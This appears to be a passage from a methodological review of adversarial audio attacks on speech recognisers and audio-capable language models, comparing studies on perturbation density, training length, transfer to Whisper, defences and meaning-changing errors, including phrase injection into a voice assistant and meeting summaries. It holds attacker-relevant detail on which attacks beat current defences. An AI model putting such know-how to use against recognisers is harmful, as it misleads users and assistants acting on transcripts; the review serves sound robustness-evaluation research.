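A targeted attack is easier when the recording is long relative to the target sentence. Schönherr and colleagues tested this by varying how many of the target's speech sounds they hid in each second of audio. They made 200 attacked recordings with different targets at each rate. The error rate was lowest at about four sounds per second and rose clearly when they hid more sounds per second. The target "I am a space invader coming for you" has about 24 speech sounds, so at four per second it needs a recording of about six seconds.

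When they later measured how often the attack reached an exact match, they allowed at most six target sounds per second. Qin and colleagues gave each recording a target about as long as the original sentence. People usually speak at ten or more sounds per second, so these targets were probably denser. The two studies also used different recognisers, so a comparison of their success rates would reflect both differences. Reporting the number of target sounds or words per second would at least let readers see the difference in density.

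Search time can change a result even more. The first attack in the *SoundBreak* table spoiled only 10.3 percent of VideoLLAMA2's correct answers, the lowest figure of the seven. *SoundBreak* also reports what happened when the researchers trained the same kind of attack for different lengths of time:

| Training examples | Training steps | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 1.93% |
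| 20,000 | 400,000 | 73.64% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 78.82% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 93.15% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 10.27% |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 87.00% |

With the largest set of examples, the attack looked harmless after 200,000 steps, but with more training it comes close to the combined attack's 96.0 percent. The table of seven attacks therefore partly reflects how quickly each attack trains. That is useful if computing time is limited, but an attacker who can train for longer would want to know how well each attack does after full training. The results are also irregular (2,000 examples did much worse than 1,000), and the paper notes that success rates are sensitive to the random starting point.

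A longer search can also make the perturbation more audible. At a moderate audibility limit, Schönherr and colleagues found that doubling the number of steps from 500 to 1,000 raised the audible excess on speech from 5.49 to 6.46 decibels. Because each step can add some noise, they advise attackers to loosen the limit slightly instead of searching much longer under a strict one. A study that reports only the audibility limit and the error rate therefore leaves out how much audible noise the search added.

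### Unfamiliar and defended recognisers

An attacker who can inspect a recogniser has a large advantage over one who has to design the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. *Hearing the Unspoken* tested this with perturbations designed against Wav2Vec 2.0. With no delay, and averaged over the four listening times, the word error rates were:

| Attack | Wav2Vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper small |
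|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 27.9% | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| one fixed perturbation | 13.8% | 8.8% | 4.6% |

On the recogniser it was built for, Semantic Gambit causes twice as many errors as the fixed perturbation. Its lead is smaller on HuBERT, a similar recogniser. On Whisper small, neither attack adds many errors, since the error rate on clean audio is already about 4 percent. A ranking based on the first recogniser therefore wouldn't help someone choose an attack on Whisper.

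The researchers attribute the difference to Whisper's architecture because four different attacks all failed on it. Whisper uses the surrounding words to fill in parts it cannot hear clearly, and it processes sound in a different form. This explanation is plausible, but it applies to perturbations at 20 decibels. The encoder attack in *SoundBreak* was also designed on a model unrelated to Whisper, and it raised Whisper large-v2's error rate by 95.9 points. Its perturbation covered the whole recording instead of three seconds and, relative to the speech, had about 150 times as much energy as the 20-decibel perturbations. The claim that attacks do not transfer to Whisper is therefore incomplete without the loudness of the perturbations.

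Attacks also seem able to transfer in the other direction with good sound quality. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, recordings designed against Whisper small gave word error rates of 52.96 percent on Whisper large, 42.12 percent on a Wav2Vec 2.0 model and 39.80 percent on a HuBERT model. These rates are well below the 75.43 percent on Whisper small, but still high. The attack changes features that describe speech sounds in general, and the researchers argue that this makes it less dependent on one recogniser.

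While Liu and colleagues attacked the voice assistant that gave Albuquerque as the capital, they also ran Zoom's transcription service in the same room. Zoom did not transcribe the injected phrase, and they take this as confirmation that people would not notice the attack. The result shows only that the attack did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser. A person might hear a strange noise without hearing any words in it, so only a listening test can show whether people would notice the attack.

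Defences can reverse a ranking too. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares attacks on an ordinary Whisper small and on versions with various defences. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the recogniser on attacked recordings with the correct transcripts. The word error rates on LibriSpeech include:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | PVP Vote defence |
|---|---|---|---|
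| none (clean audio) | 4.75% | 5.72% | 4.80% |
| silencing sound before the speech | 99.52% | 6.11% | 79.52% |
| VMI-FGSM, a gradient-based search | 78.84% | 30.29% | 78.34% |
| the paper's feature-vocoder attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 78.60% |

Without a defence, the silencing attack is the strongest of the three and the new attack is the weakest. Adversarial training makes the silencing attack nearly harmless and leaves the new attack strongest. With PVP Vote, all three are about equally damaging. The new attack's lead after adversarial training is impressive, but the developers of that defence designed it for a different kind of attack. Testing the new attack on a recogniser trained with feature-vocoder recordings would be a fairer way to judge how long its advantage lasts. The results do show which attack works best against existing defences, which is what an attacker today would care about.

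### Errors that change the meaning

Even when two attacks are equally loud, take equal effort and target the same recogniser, the one that causes the higher word error rate may do less harm. Suppose someone says, "Okay so um I think that we are going to pay the whole invoice on Friday." One attack makes the recogniser write "we will pay the whole invoice Friday", and another makes it insert "not" after "are". The first transcript has ten errors in 16 words, a word error rate of 62.5 percent, but a reader would still understand the plan to pay on Friday. The second has one error, a rate of 6.25 percent, but it reverses the speaker's meaning.

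Real examples exist in both directions, such as the garbled commands that still turned on a light and the "Feet down" error described earlier. The two demonstrations by Liu and colleagues are also examples. In their over-the-air tests, the injected phrase appeared in 91.5 percent of attempts on average, and the rest of the transcript had an error rate of only about 2 percent compared with the recogniser's normal output. That low rate helps the attacker because an otherwise correct transcript is easier to believe.

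These examples show that word error rate doesn't always match the harm an attack does, but not how often the two differ. Liu and colleagues describe one conversation with an assistant and one meeting summary, and do not report how many other questions or meetings the injected phrases would have affected. Over many transcripts, a higher word error rate probably goes with more lost meaning, since a transcript with no correct words conveys little. The relation is likely to be weakest at low and middle rates, where the loss of meaning depends on which words are wrong. Researchers could measure it by grouping attacked transcripts by word error rate and counting how often an assistant, a search program or a human reader still gets the right result from each group.

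Qin and colleagues make a related argument for studying only targeted attacks. They write that untargeted attacks often cause only spelling errors and are therefore less interesting. This was a fair criticism of some early attacks, but it doesn't apply to an attack that produces an empty or unrelated transcript. A targeted attack may also do no harm, depending on the chosen sentence and on who or what acts on it.

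Some models answer a spoken question or describe a recording without first producing a transcript, so there may be no text to compare word by word. A judge must then decide whether the answer is right. For video descriptions, *SoundBreak* uses the language model mentioned earlier, which accepts small omissions but rejects a wrong person, action or place. According to this judge, all seven attacks had success rates between 41.5 and 59.5 percent, including the one aimed at internal states, which made only 15.1 percent of correct multiple-choice answers wrong. Free descriptions may be easier to disrupt because they contain more details that can go wrong, or the judge may change its verdict when only the wording differs. Adding harmless noise to the same videos would show how many verdicts change without an attack, and having people check a sample would show how often the judge is right, but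 the paper reports neither test.
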